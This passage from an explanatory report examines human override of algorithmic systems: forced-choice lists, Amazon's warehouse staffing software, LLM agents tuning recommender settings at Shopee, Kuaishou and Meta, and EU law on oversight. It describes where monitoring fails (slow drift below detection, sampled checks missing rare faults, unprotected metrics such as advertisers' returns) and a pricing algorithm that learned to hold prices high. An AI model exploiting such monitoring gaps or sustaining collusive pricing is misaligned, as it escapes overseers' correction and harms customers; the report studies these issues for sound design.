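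worst loss on the list + α × (worst loss off the list − worst loss on the list)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose the list contains "cold" and "flu", α is 5%, and meningitis is not on the list. Sending the patient home costs at most 1 if the list is right, but 100 if the patient has meningitis. A test costs 3 whatever the illness. Judged by the list alone, sending the patient home looks better. But its worst expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × 99, or 5.95, so the doctor should order the test. A hospital that confined doctors to the listed diagnoses would therefore still need to let them order tests for other diseases.

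### Lists for a series of decisions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, October 2025) extended forced choice to problems in which each decision affects the next. An AI system scores every available action by how well things are likely to turn out afterwards. The method rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0, then keeps every action whose score is within ε (epsilon) of the best. The person must choose from these actions, which are called the action set.

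Suppose five actions have scaled scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The table leaves out a small random term that the method uses.

| ε | Lowest score allowed | Actions on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.0 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | All five |

With ε = 0 the AI in effect makes the decision, and with ε = 1 the person has complete freedom. The best value of ε therefore does at least as well on average as either the AI or the person alone. But the best value depends on how well people choose, so a designer has to find it by trial.

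The method makes this search easier by adding a small random amount to the score of every action except the best. Without it, the action that scores 0.9 would go from appearing on no lists when ε was 0.099 to appearing on all of them when ε was 0.1, so people's results could change abruptly. With the random amount used in the experiment, that action would appear on about 5% of lists when ε was 0.08, on 32% when ε was 0.09 and on all of them from 0.1. Average results then change gradually, so a trial at one value of ε helps predict the results at nearby values.

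The search divides the range from 0 to 1 into halves and tests the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75, on a few people. If a midpoint does so badly that its half is unlikely to contain the best value, the search drops that half. It then splits whatever remains in two and tests the new midpoints more thoroughly, repeating this until it has used its allotted trials. How soon it can drop part of the range depends on how fast results can change with ε. The limit on this rate that Straitouri and colleagues prove is too loose to be useful here, and their search used a much tighter one.

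The rescaling also makes the list depend on the worst action available, so a designer should be careful with it. Suppose four actions would earn £100, £95, £60 and £10. With ε = 0.1, the list contains the first two. If a fifth action becomes available that would lose £900, the list contains the first four, because the £90 gap between the best and the fourth is less than a tenth of the new £1,000 range.

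### Fighting a wildfire on a grid

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method with a computer game in which a fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. The player tries to keep as many tiles as possible from catching fire. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. A tile left to burn goes out after three turns. When the method is in use, the player can choose only among the burning tiles that the AI rates highly.

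The researchers recruited 1,600 people online to play ten games each. They tested many values of ε, with 400 games for each, and doubled the pay of the top tenth of players. Players did best when ε was around 0.1. With these lists, they did 29.65% better than players without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

The percentages refer almost exactly to the number of tiles that caught fire. If unaided players lost 50 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 36.0 and players with lists about 35.2. The AI alone would therefore lose 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, and adding a person would save less than one more. An organisation that could let the AI act alone would have to decide whether that saving justified paying someone to make every move.

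Even the small gain over the AI may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best of many settings after seeing the results. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and several settings beat the AI.

The players' contribution is less clear. They had no private information, since the AI received the state of the same grid. Presumably they corrected some weaknesses in the AI's scores, in which case a better AI might leave them less to correct. A comparison with random choices from the same lists would show how much of the gain came from the players' judgement.

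In replays on the recorded games, the search for ε found better values than a search that spread its trials evenly. But one replay had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played, so it must have reused some results. A company whose staff make a few dozen such decisions a week could not search that thoroughly.

### When the person knows something the system does not

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways people use a list of options. Some first decide what they would choose and then look for it on the list. Others read the list first and consider only what is on it. If the right option is missing, the first group may notice but cannot choose it, while the second may never think of it. An organisation could at least learn about the gap from the first group by letting them report it.

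Private information makes the problem worse. A list that contains the best order on 95% of days may omit it on every day when there is a school fair. If the person knows nothing extra, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to produce the best decisions. Forced choice is therefore most promising where people's knowledge helps them choose among the system's top options but rarely gives them reason to choose anything else.

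Suppose the strawberry manager likes full shelves and would order 60 punnets every day. Given a list of only 35, 40 or 45, they order 45. On an ordinary day this earns £1.25 less than the best order, whereas ordering 60 earns £20 less. On the day of the fair, 45 punnets earn £135 when 60 would have earned £180, so the list costs the shop £45. With this manager, the shop earns more overall by using the list unless there is a fair on more than about 29% of days. With a manager who orders 60 only when there is a fair, the list can only lose the shop money.

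An "Other" button would help the second manager, but the first would press it every day. The button reduced accuracy in the photograph experiment, but participants there saw the same photographs as the classifier and had no private information, so the result may not hold for staff who know about something like a school fair. A shop could combine the list with an override budget by letting managers choose something outside the list a few times a week, but none of these experiments tested that.

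There is some evidence from professionals. In their paper on harm, Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. But showing clinicians a list is different from confining them to it. The experiments on forced choice described here used photographs and a game, with participants recruited online. The wildfire researchers call their game a "toy" and want to see the method tested on real tasks. In a trial with shop managers, it would help if they wrote down the order they wanted before seeing the list, so that head office could count how often the list ruled out a better order.

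## What happens when people can no longer override single decisions?

If head office cuts the list of permitted orders to a single number, the strawberry manager can no longer override the software. Some organisations do this deliberately because they think overrides cost too much. Others end up in much the same position because their software acts too often for anyone to check each decision. In both cases, people can still control the system as a whole by setting its goals and limits or switching it off.

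### Staffing at Amazon's warehouses

In June 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing software that moves warehouse workers between areas as the number of packages changes. The software rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a newsletter article on the report. Amazon's internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes both figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

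A second Business Insider report, in July, described managers who ignored the software, asked engineers to turn it off or found ways round it. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) reports that Amazon's documents mention warehouses that kept too many workers in place, edited time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes. According to the documents, good recommendations are not enough unless the software can enforce them. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations and counted fewer manual changes as a sign of success.

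Amazon says the report's premise is wrong. It says it is piloting the tools at a small number of US warehouses, and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. It also says the quotations came from an early planning document and the internal messages from only a few managers. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can leave managers in charge during a pilot and plan to restrict them later. The messages show what some managers objected to, but not how many agreed with them or whether the managers' changes made the warehouses more productive.

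Some of the managers said the software lacked information they had. One asked whether it knew that Henry, who is 6 foot 3, was far better at "chasing" than the 67-year-old Henrietta, who is under 5 feet. This may be private information or a stereotype about age and size. Amazon could find out by comparing the two workers' results.

Others described what sound like faults. The software repeatedly sent packages round the warehouse instead of having workers process them the first time, and workers could not accept new tasks while systems synchronised. If Amazon enforces a faulty instruction, every affected warehouse has to follow it until an engineer fixes the fault.

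Managers also complained that the software cut staff after brief dips in package numbers. Suppose a worker needs four minutes to walk to another area and four to walk back. Moving them loses eight minutes of work, so it is worthwhile only if the dip lasts longer than that. Software that rechecks every three minutes could call the worker back before they arrive. Amazon could solve this by including walking time in the calculation, without giving managers any more discretion.

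Enforcement is best justified where managers kept workers to protect their own area's output, because the warehouse as a whole loses if another area needs those workers more. But the data doesn't show whether a manager kept an extra worker for that reason or because they had spotted a fault, so a target for fewer manual changes discourages both.

### Measuring a system by enforcing it

Amazon's documents also say that it enforces the software's recommendations partly to measure their accuracy. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* suggests that constant overrides made the system harder to improve. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would no longer see what managers could have achieved by making their own decisions. Enforcing recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts would let it compare the software's results with the managers', much as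 Zalando did when it blocked a random share of its managers' discounts.

Enforcement can also make the data worse. Suppose a job takes ten hours of work and the software allots nine. The manager keeps an extra worker for an hour and edits the records to show nine. If the software learns from those records, it will allot nine hours next time, and the manager will have to hide the extra hour again.

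Even under enforcement, managers at Amazon found someone who could overrule the software. Soon after the company first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily. Other managers wanted the heads of warehouses to have their own switch.

### A drug alert that doctors could hardly bypass

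Waiting minutes for a product manager to answer may be acceptable in a warehouse, but not in a hospital. In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an alert that made it very difficult for doctors to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause serious bleeding. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert was delaying treatment. Four patients who needed immediate treatment had clinically important delays, according to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies.

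The alert correctly flagged the combination as dangerous, but it did not account for patients who could not wait. Ordinary alerts avoid this problem by letting the doctor continue, but doctors then override a large share of them. A hospital therefore has to weigh the harm from combinations that doctors should have avoided against the harm from delays.

Suppose doctors order a combination of two drugs for 100 patients, of whom 95 could safely take something else and five need both drugs at once. An ordinary alert changes 20 of the 95 orders. An alert that nobody can bypass changes all 95 but delays treatment for the other five. If the combination seriously harms one patient in 100, the 75 additional changes prevent an average of 0.75 cases of serious harm (75 × 0.01). The stricter alert does more harm than good, compared with the ordinary one, if each delay has more than a 15% chance of causing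 equally serious harm, because 5 × 0.15 is also 0.75.

A quick bypass for urgent cases would avoid most of the delays, provided doctors did not start calling every case urgent. When the user has no time to decide, the FAA's standard for automation accepts a veto that cannot be bypassed. That makes sense if the machine has to act before a pilot can. In the drug trial, however, the doctor had already decided, and the patient could not wait for someone to lift the veto.

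Strom and colleagues' result is not an argument against alerts in general. Almost all the studies in the review found that alerts improved prescribing.

### Giving up control and using the system less

Taking away overrides may put people off a system they can choose not to use, since being able to adjust its forecasts even slightly makes them more willing to use it. But Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* that the participants in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2018 study also made frequent adjustments that reduced accuracy.

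Normann and colleagues ran an experiment in which 300 participants played rival firms in pairs. In each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 for the same product. Sixty simulated customers then bought from the cheaper firm, as long as it charged no more than 4. If both charged 4, they shared the customers and earned 120 points each. A firm that cut its price to 3 while its rival charged 4 took all the customers and earned 180.

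The researchers offered some participants an algorithm that had learned, by playing against other algorithms, to keep prices high. It charges 4 as long as both firms do. If either firm charges a different price, it charges 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. Two firms that always follow it each earn 120 points per round.

Each participant played five pricing games of many rounds. A third had no algorithm, a third could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could use the same algorithm as advice and override any price.

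| Arrangement | How often participants chose the algorithm | Points per round if both firms chose it | Average market price in the last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | 3.12 |
| Full handover | 53% | 120 | 2.72 |
| Advice with free override | 82% | 69 | 2.22 |

The freedom to override made participants 29 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but it cut earnings by 43% in pairs where both participants chose the algorithm. Participants often undercut their rival when the algorithm recommended a price of 4. When it then recommended 1, they charged more in about a third or more of cases, which delayed the return to 4.

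Across all five games, firms earned an average of roughly 88 points a round where participants could hand their pricing over fully to an algorithm and 66 where they could override it. But under full handover, some participants who set their own prices repeatedly undercut rivals who had committed to the algorithm. In these mixed pairs, the firm with the algorithm earned 57 points a round and its rival 95. Participants became less willing to use the algorithm as the games went on, and by the last game prices were highest where nobody had an algorithm.

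These profits came from high prices, so customers were better off when participants overrode the algorithm. Overrides probably cost less in other settings than in this experiment, because a manager who changes a strawberry order, for example, does not start a price war.

Still, the same trade-off applies to any system that people can refuse. Suppose 100 independently owned strawberry shops can each gain £10 a day by following some ordering software exactly. If overrides are impossible and 53 shops use the software, they gain £530 a day in total. If overrides are allowed and 82 shops use it, the total gain is larger as long as overrides cost each of those shops less than about £3.50 a day.

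A small permitted adjustment might do better than either. If the freedom to change an order by two punnets, at a cost of about 20p a day, attracts 82 shops, they gain about £800 in total. But the adjustment would mostly make owners feel in control, since an owner who wanted 60 punnets on the day of the school fair could order only 42.

An employer can require its staff to use a system, so it may care less about whether they accept it. The hidden hours at Amazon suggest that such requirements have limits, because people who cannot openly refuse a system may find less visible ways to do so.

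### When software acts too often to check

Software at Amazon rechecks staffing every three minutes. A manager who spent one minute on each set of recommendations would spend a third of the day on them. As decisions become more frequent, people may keep the right to override each one but rarely have time to use it.

Google's data centres are an early example of limits replacing case-by-case approval. Software from its sister company DeepMind first recommended how to run the cooling equipment, and staff chose which recommendations to follow. In 2018, the companies announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A separate control system at the data centre checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could take back control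 at any time.

Cooling suits this arrangement because engineers know most of the ways it can go wrong. They can measure the temperature continuously and switch to ordinary controls if it exceeds a set maximum. A company that recommends products or videos has a harder task, because a bad recommendation may only annoy people slightly and the effects may take months to appear.

Nobody at such a company approves each customer's list of recommendations, but until recently engineers did approve changes to the settings behind the lists, such as how much weight to give to advertising. Three papers, all written by the companies' own staff, describe systems that change these settings with the help of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, a system at the online shopping company Shopee. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang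 and colleagues, 2026) covers the Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou, and *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers two services at Meta.

| | Shopee | Kuaishou | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software changes | Weights in the formula that ranks products | Rules that stop similar products from filling a list | The share of videos from each source, or the computing power for each group of users |
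| Length of a round | About 4 hours | 3–5 days | 3 days |
| Does a person approve each change before it goes live? | No | Yes | No |
| What people still do | Set goals and limits, freeze settings, approve wider release | Define permitted changes, audit findings, review proposals | Set the goal and budget, monitor results |

The new systems save a lot of time. At Shopee, engineers used to spend one or two hours on each round and completed about one a day, whereas Sortify completes about six a day. At Kuaishou, a round used to take two to three weeks. The new system there still uses about three days of reviewers' time.

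### What limits can guarantee

Kuaishou's software can make only four kinds of change, which staff fix in advance. It can adjust how similar two products must be to count as alike, how strongly to separate similar products, how often a type of product may appear, and how the catalogue groups products. The language model cannot write new code, change the goal or alter parts of the catalogue that staff have not opened to it.

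Staff also limit the size of each change. The similarity threshold, for instance, can move by at most 0.15 at a time. This keeps one bad decision from doing much damage, but a series of permitted steps can still add up to a large change. Sortify's language model can at most double the penalty for breaking a constraint in one round, so at six rounds a day it could multiply the penalty by 64. Shopee therefore also keeps these penalties between 1,000 and 80,000, however many rounds the system runs.

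At Meta, the operator sets a budget, and a separate program checks every proposal and replaces any that would exceed the budget with the closest one that fits. This keeps changes within budget but doesn't guarantee that they help. On a video service, the system's second attempt stayed within budget but moved resources between sources too aggressively, and an experiment comparing users with and without the change found no measurable benefit. After several more cycles, the system found an allocation that increased viewing sessions by 0.16% without using more resources.

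Limits are least useful for results that nobody thought to protect. In one 25-hour run at Shopee, the system was meant to increase sales without losing too many orders or too much advertising revenue. Cheng and colleagues list no constraint on advertisers' returns on their spending. From the third round to the seventh, those returns were 1% to 11% lower than in the control group. Sales were 9.2% higher in the seventh round, but that figure comes from a quiet early-morning period and may be partly luck.

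Shopee was already measuring advertisers' returns, so it could easily have added a limit once someone decided that a fall in returns mattered. The run was also too short to show whether dissatisfied advertisers would leave, and losing them might have outweighed the higher sales.

### Freezing, testing and reversing

Sortify's results in a second country show why Shopee still needs people to decide when to stop. During the first 11 rounds, sales were on average 2.4% lower than in the control group. Staff then narrowed the range of settings the software could try, changed the constraints and restarted it. In the next 12 rounds, only one group of settings increased both sales and advertising revenue. Staff froze those settings, as the software would otherwise have kept trying others.

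They then tested the frozen settings for a week on 10% of users. Sales per user rose by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58%, and Shopee released the settings more widely. The separate test was important because the best result from many short rounds is likely to be partly luck. If people had not frozen the settings and ordered the test, the system might have kept moving away from its best result.

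Testing a change on a few customers also reduces the damage if it goes wrong. The expected damage is

harm per hour if everyone is affected × share of customers affected × hours until someone reverses the change

Suppose a bad setting would cost a company £1,000 an hour if it reached every customer. If the company notices the problem after four hours, it loses £4,000 with a full release, but £100 with a release to 2.5% of customers, the share that Kuaishou used. If the harm takes a month to notice, even the small release costs £18,000.

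Kuaishou's system automatically reverses a change if a live result falls below a set limit. This is faster than waiting for a person, but it catches only drops that are large enough to detect in results the company monitors. Meta's system cut computing costs on another service by millions of dollars a year without a statistically detectable change in engagement (how much people used the service). Losses too small to detect could still add up over many changes. If a system lowered engagement by 0.05% every three days, too little for each test to detect, engagement would be about 6% lower after a year. A company could guard against this by keeping a small group of users on the original settings for the whole year.

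Reversing a change also restores only the settings. It does not bring back an advertiser who has left or the hours a patient spent waiting for a drug.

### Checking a sample

Kuaishou's reviewers also check a random 1% of the problems the software finds and 1% of its explanations for them. If a fault affects 300 cases, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects only ten, the chance is about 10%. Random checks are therefore likely to miss rare faults, even serious ones.

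A full human check would not necessarily find more problems. In a test on 500 lists of recommendations, people working alone found 36 with problems. The software flagged 142, and reviewers agreed with 95% of its choices. Some reviewers may have agreed too readily because the software had already flagged the list, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

Azhar and colleagues expect automatic limits to gradually replace human supervision at Meta as confidence in the system grows. A good record justifies less supervision of the kinds of error it would have revealed, but it provides little evidence about errors that have not yet had a chance to occur.

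### Errors that nobody planned for

The table compares the controls by the errors they are likely to catch.

| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Override of a single decision | A local exception that the person knows about | Errors in decisions that nobody has time to check |
| List of permitted changes | A kind of change that nobody authorised | A bad choice among the permitted changes |
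| Limit on the size of each change | A sudden large error | Slow drift, or a day that needs a large change |
| Test on a few customers | Harm that appears in the measured results | Harm that is slow or that nobody measures |
| Automatic reversal | A clear fall in a monitored result | Harm to anything else |
| Switching the system off | Any serious fault, once someone notices it | Problems too local to justify stopping everything |

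Suppose the strawberry chain's supplier discovers that a batch is contaminated. The software still orders 40 punnets for each shop, which is within every limit. If managers could override the order, one who had heard the news would reduce it to zero. If they cannot, someone at head office has to stop the orders for the whole chain.

Head office would switch off the software for contaminated fruit, but not for a school fair. If ordering by hand loses each shop £5 a day, switching off the software in 100 shops for a day costs £500, and the larger order for the fair gains only £60. Giving each shop its own switch, as some Amazon managers wanted for their warehouses, would solve this. But it would also let managers override the software freely again, and a manager who likes full shelves could switch it off every day.

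Monitoring can also fail because an organisation measures the wrong result. One hospital study in the review of alerts examined an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced the alert. If the hospital had checked only how long patients took antibiotics, it might have counted the alert as a success.

People who cannot change a decision can still report that they disagree with it. Suppose five of the chain's 100 managers object to their orders on a normal day, and 80 object after hearing about the contamination. Head office can then stop the orders even if it never made a rule about contaminated fruit. One manager's objection because of a school fair would not justify stopping the orders, but someone could approve a larger order for that shop. This depends on managers still reading the orders, which they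 have less reason to do once they can no longer change them.

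## What does the law require of human override?

In the European Union, a retailer can normally let software set the price of a coat without giving anyone the power to change it, but a ride-hailing company has much less freedom to let software decide whether a driver may keep working. The difference comes mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive.

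People often confuse three questions about these laws: whether staff can override the system, whether the person affected can demand a human review, and whether an employer can tell its staff how to use the system. Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for cheating and proposes closing the account. A support worker may have the authority to reject the proposal, and the courier may have the right to make the company review the closure. As the support worker's employer, the company can normally give instructions about using the software, such as requiring a supervisor to approve every rejection.

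A company might let support workers reject any proposal but ignore couriers who complain. Or it might offer every courier a review but tell the reviewers to side with the software, which makes the review worthless. The strawberry manager has only the authority head office grants, because nobody has a legal right to a human decision about punnets.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

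In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this article and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Some drivers lost access temporarily, and some with persistently low ratings lost it permanently. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

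According to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), the Dutch authority classed the blocks as automated decisions because no human took part in them. How much a human would have had to do is less clear. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. So a company may still break the rule if a clerk simply confirms everything the software proposes.

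Article 22 protects the driver. It gives Uber's staff no right to override anything, and it does not require the human who intervenes to judge better than the software.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still negotiating the proposal in summer 2026.

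### Systems that rate or assign workers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with staff who use a system. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

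The organisation can still decide who the overseers are. A warehouse could give the authority to one trained supervisor per shift instead of every team leader. But some of the limits that can work for prices and stock do not fit well with the words "in any particular situation". An overseer with a budget of two overrides a week could not reject a third bad decision. The warehouse could probably impose such a budget on team leaders as long as the supervisor had no limit. No court has tested this, and Article 14 leaves some room because it requires only what is appropriate and proportionate.

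Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* quotes the part about work. It covers software that:

- recruits or selects people;
- makes decisions on terms of work, promotion or dismissal;
- allocates tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits;
- monitors and evaluates people's performance and behaviour.

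The reason, according to *Recital 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that these systems can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

Law firms disagree about how much this list covers. Ropes & Gray thinks the tools its clients commonly ask about are generally not high-risk. Lewis Silkin, in *AI recruitment*, expects the list to cover most workplace decisions with a serious impact, but is unsure about AI-supported shift scheduling.

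The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines help a little in deciding which systems are high-risk. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the test is whether the software meaningfully shapes the result, so a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. Routine operational tools with little effect on workers can fall outside the rules. However, a system on the list cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work.

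None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act does not apply its high-risk rules to designs already on the market when those rules take effect, unless someone later changes them significantly. If a software company first sells a staffing system in November 2027, a warehouse that buys the same design in 2029 does not have to follow the rules. They would apply if the warehouse instead bought a competitor's system launched in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030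 even if nobody has changed them.

### Couriers and drivers

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which covers people who find work through apps, goes further than the other two laws. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and to give these overseers the authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. The AI Act does not protect overseers in this way, though such protection might matter where managers discourage overrides, as they did in Polish employment offices.

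Workers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and have a human review the most important ones. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), the EU directive on gig work allows only a human to suspend workers or end their contracts. This is stricter than the GDPR, under which a platform might argue that its contract with a driver requires automatic blocking and offer a human review afterwards. The directive still allows software to recommend these decisions, so the human might accept a bad recommendation too easily.

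Simet and Bacciarelli also describe a 2020 ruling in which a Bologna court found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers. The system reduced their access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. An overseer with the power to override the system could have restored a courier's access after hearing the reason, but changing the software would have helped everyone in the same position. The directive also covers such changes, requiring platforms to consult workers' representatives before making them.

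EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark.

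A directive does not normally bind companies until a country puts it into national law, so platform workers in most of the EU cannot yet rely on these rules. Countries that miss the deadline risk fines. In 2025, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting rules to protect whistle-blowers.

### What falls outside the rules

Most software that orders stock or prices products is outside all three laws. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about people, Annex III of the AI Act does not list stock ordering or ordinary pricing, and the Platform Work Directive covers only platforms that organise paid work.

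Prices that depend on the individual customer can come under the rules. The AI Act treats software that sets prices for life or health insurance as high-risk. Under the GDPR, a personalised price might count as a significant decision if it is high enough to shut someone out of an important service.

Software can also be high-risk because it is a safety component, for example in a machine or an electricity network. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that software used only to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component, unless a fault in it would endanger health and safety. A program that lowers an office's energy bill would normally be exempt, though one with a fault that could cut off a town's heating might not be.

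The AI Act also does not cover programs that only apply rules written by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by replacing a learning system with a simple formula.

The table shows how the three laws apply to four uses of AI software.

| What the software does | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act's oversight rules | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a manager's price change | No | No | No |
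| Sets how many workers each area needs | Normally no | Probably not | Only on a platform |
| Sends named workers to an area because of their speed | Only if the effect on the worker is serious | Yes | Only on a platform |
| Closes a driver's account without a human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A blocked price change

If a fashion retailer permanently blocked the lower-ranked half of its managers' discounts, using a filter like the one Zalando tested, the managers would have no right under these laws to have their prices applied. Their authority came from the employer, which can reduce or remove it.

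This changes if the retailer uses the filter's results to judge the managers. Software that turns the number of each manager's rejected proposals into a score for promotions is evaluating people's performance, which is on the high-risk list. A filter that gives more freedom to managers whose past overrides earned money is a borderline case, because it makes decisions about prices but treats employees differently based on their past behaviour.

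National law may add other duties. Parekh and Bell note in *EU Platform Work Directive* that German works councils, which employees elect, have a say in introducing technical equipment designed to monitor staff. A German retailer that wants to record each manager's overrides might therefore need the works council's agreement, which could make it harder to collect the data that a good filter needs.

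### An enforced move to another area

Suppose a European warehouse enforces its staffing software's decisions, as Amazon has considered doing in the United States. If the software only calculates that packing needs three more people, and a team leader picks them, it is probably a routine operational tool. If the software picks the workers itself based on their recorded speed, it is allocating tasks by individual behaviour. It is also evaluating each worker's performance, so the exemption does not apply.

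From December 2027, a new system of this second kind would need an overseer who could reverse any worker's move. The warehouse could deny this power to team leaders, as long as someone else had it.

The overseer would also need enough time to intervene. The AI Act does not require anyone to check every move, which could be impossible if the software reassigns staff every few minutes. But an overseer who hears about a bad move only after the shift has ended cannot usefully override it, so workers would need a quick way to object.

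Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not apply to moving a worker to a different area for one afternoon, because the effect is not serious enough. Uber's temporary blocks were serious because drivers lost their income from the app while blocked. Software that kept giving slower workers fewer paid hours would be closer to Uber's case.

The Platform Work Directive probably would not apply either. Parekh and Bell list four conditions that a business must meet to count as a platform, including that it provides its service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, such as an app, and that it does so at the request of the person who receives the service. An ordinary warehouse that employs its own staff is unlikely to meet all four. Even on a delivery platform, software could assign each order without a human's approval, as long as the platform had overseers who could override it.

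### Do people have the abilities these laws assume?

An operator with the legal authority to override a system may still use that authority badly. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that software makes alone, while the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that nearly all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can reliably do what the policies ask, and that most research suggests they cannot.

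Green is more worried that such policies make bad systems look acceptable. By promising that a human will check the results, an agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the caseworker who failed to notice.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that decides 50 of every 1,000 cases wrongly. Reviewers correct 20 of those mistakes but reverse 40 decisions that were right. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to 70, although the office can truthfully say that a human checked every case. Without a trial, the office would not know that the checks had added errors.

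Green's argument fits the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. It fits the Allegheny County hotline less well, because workers there had their own information and corrected many scores that were too low. "Cannot reliably" therefore describes the average case fairly but is too pessimistic for some jobs.

Green proposes two-stage institutional oversight instead of banning government algorithms or letting them run unsupervised. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, the agency should not use it even with a human in charge. Second, the agency would publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had had a chance to review it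 and had approved it through a democratic process.

The AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights before using the systems, and to describe the human oversight they plan. But they do not have to prove that the oversight works or ask the public to approve it.

Green's proposal would stop the benefits office from counting its reviewers as a safeguard until it had tested them. It would be less useful against faults that appear later, such as the database errors in Allegheny County, because no review before launch can examine them. An agency would still need someone who could act when a system went wrong after passing its review.

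### When oversight is likely to help

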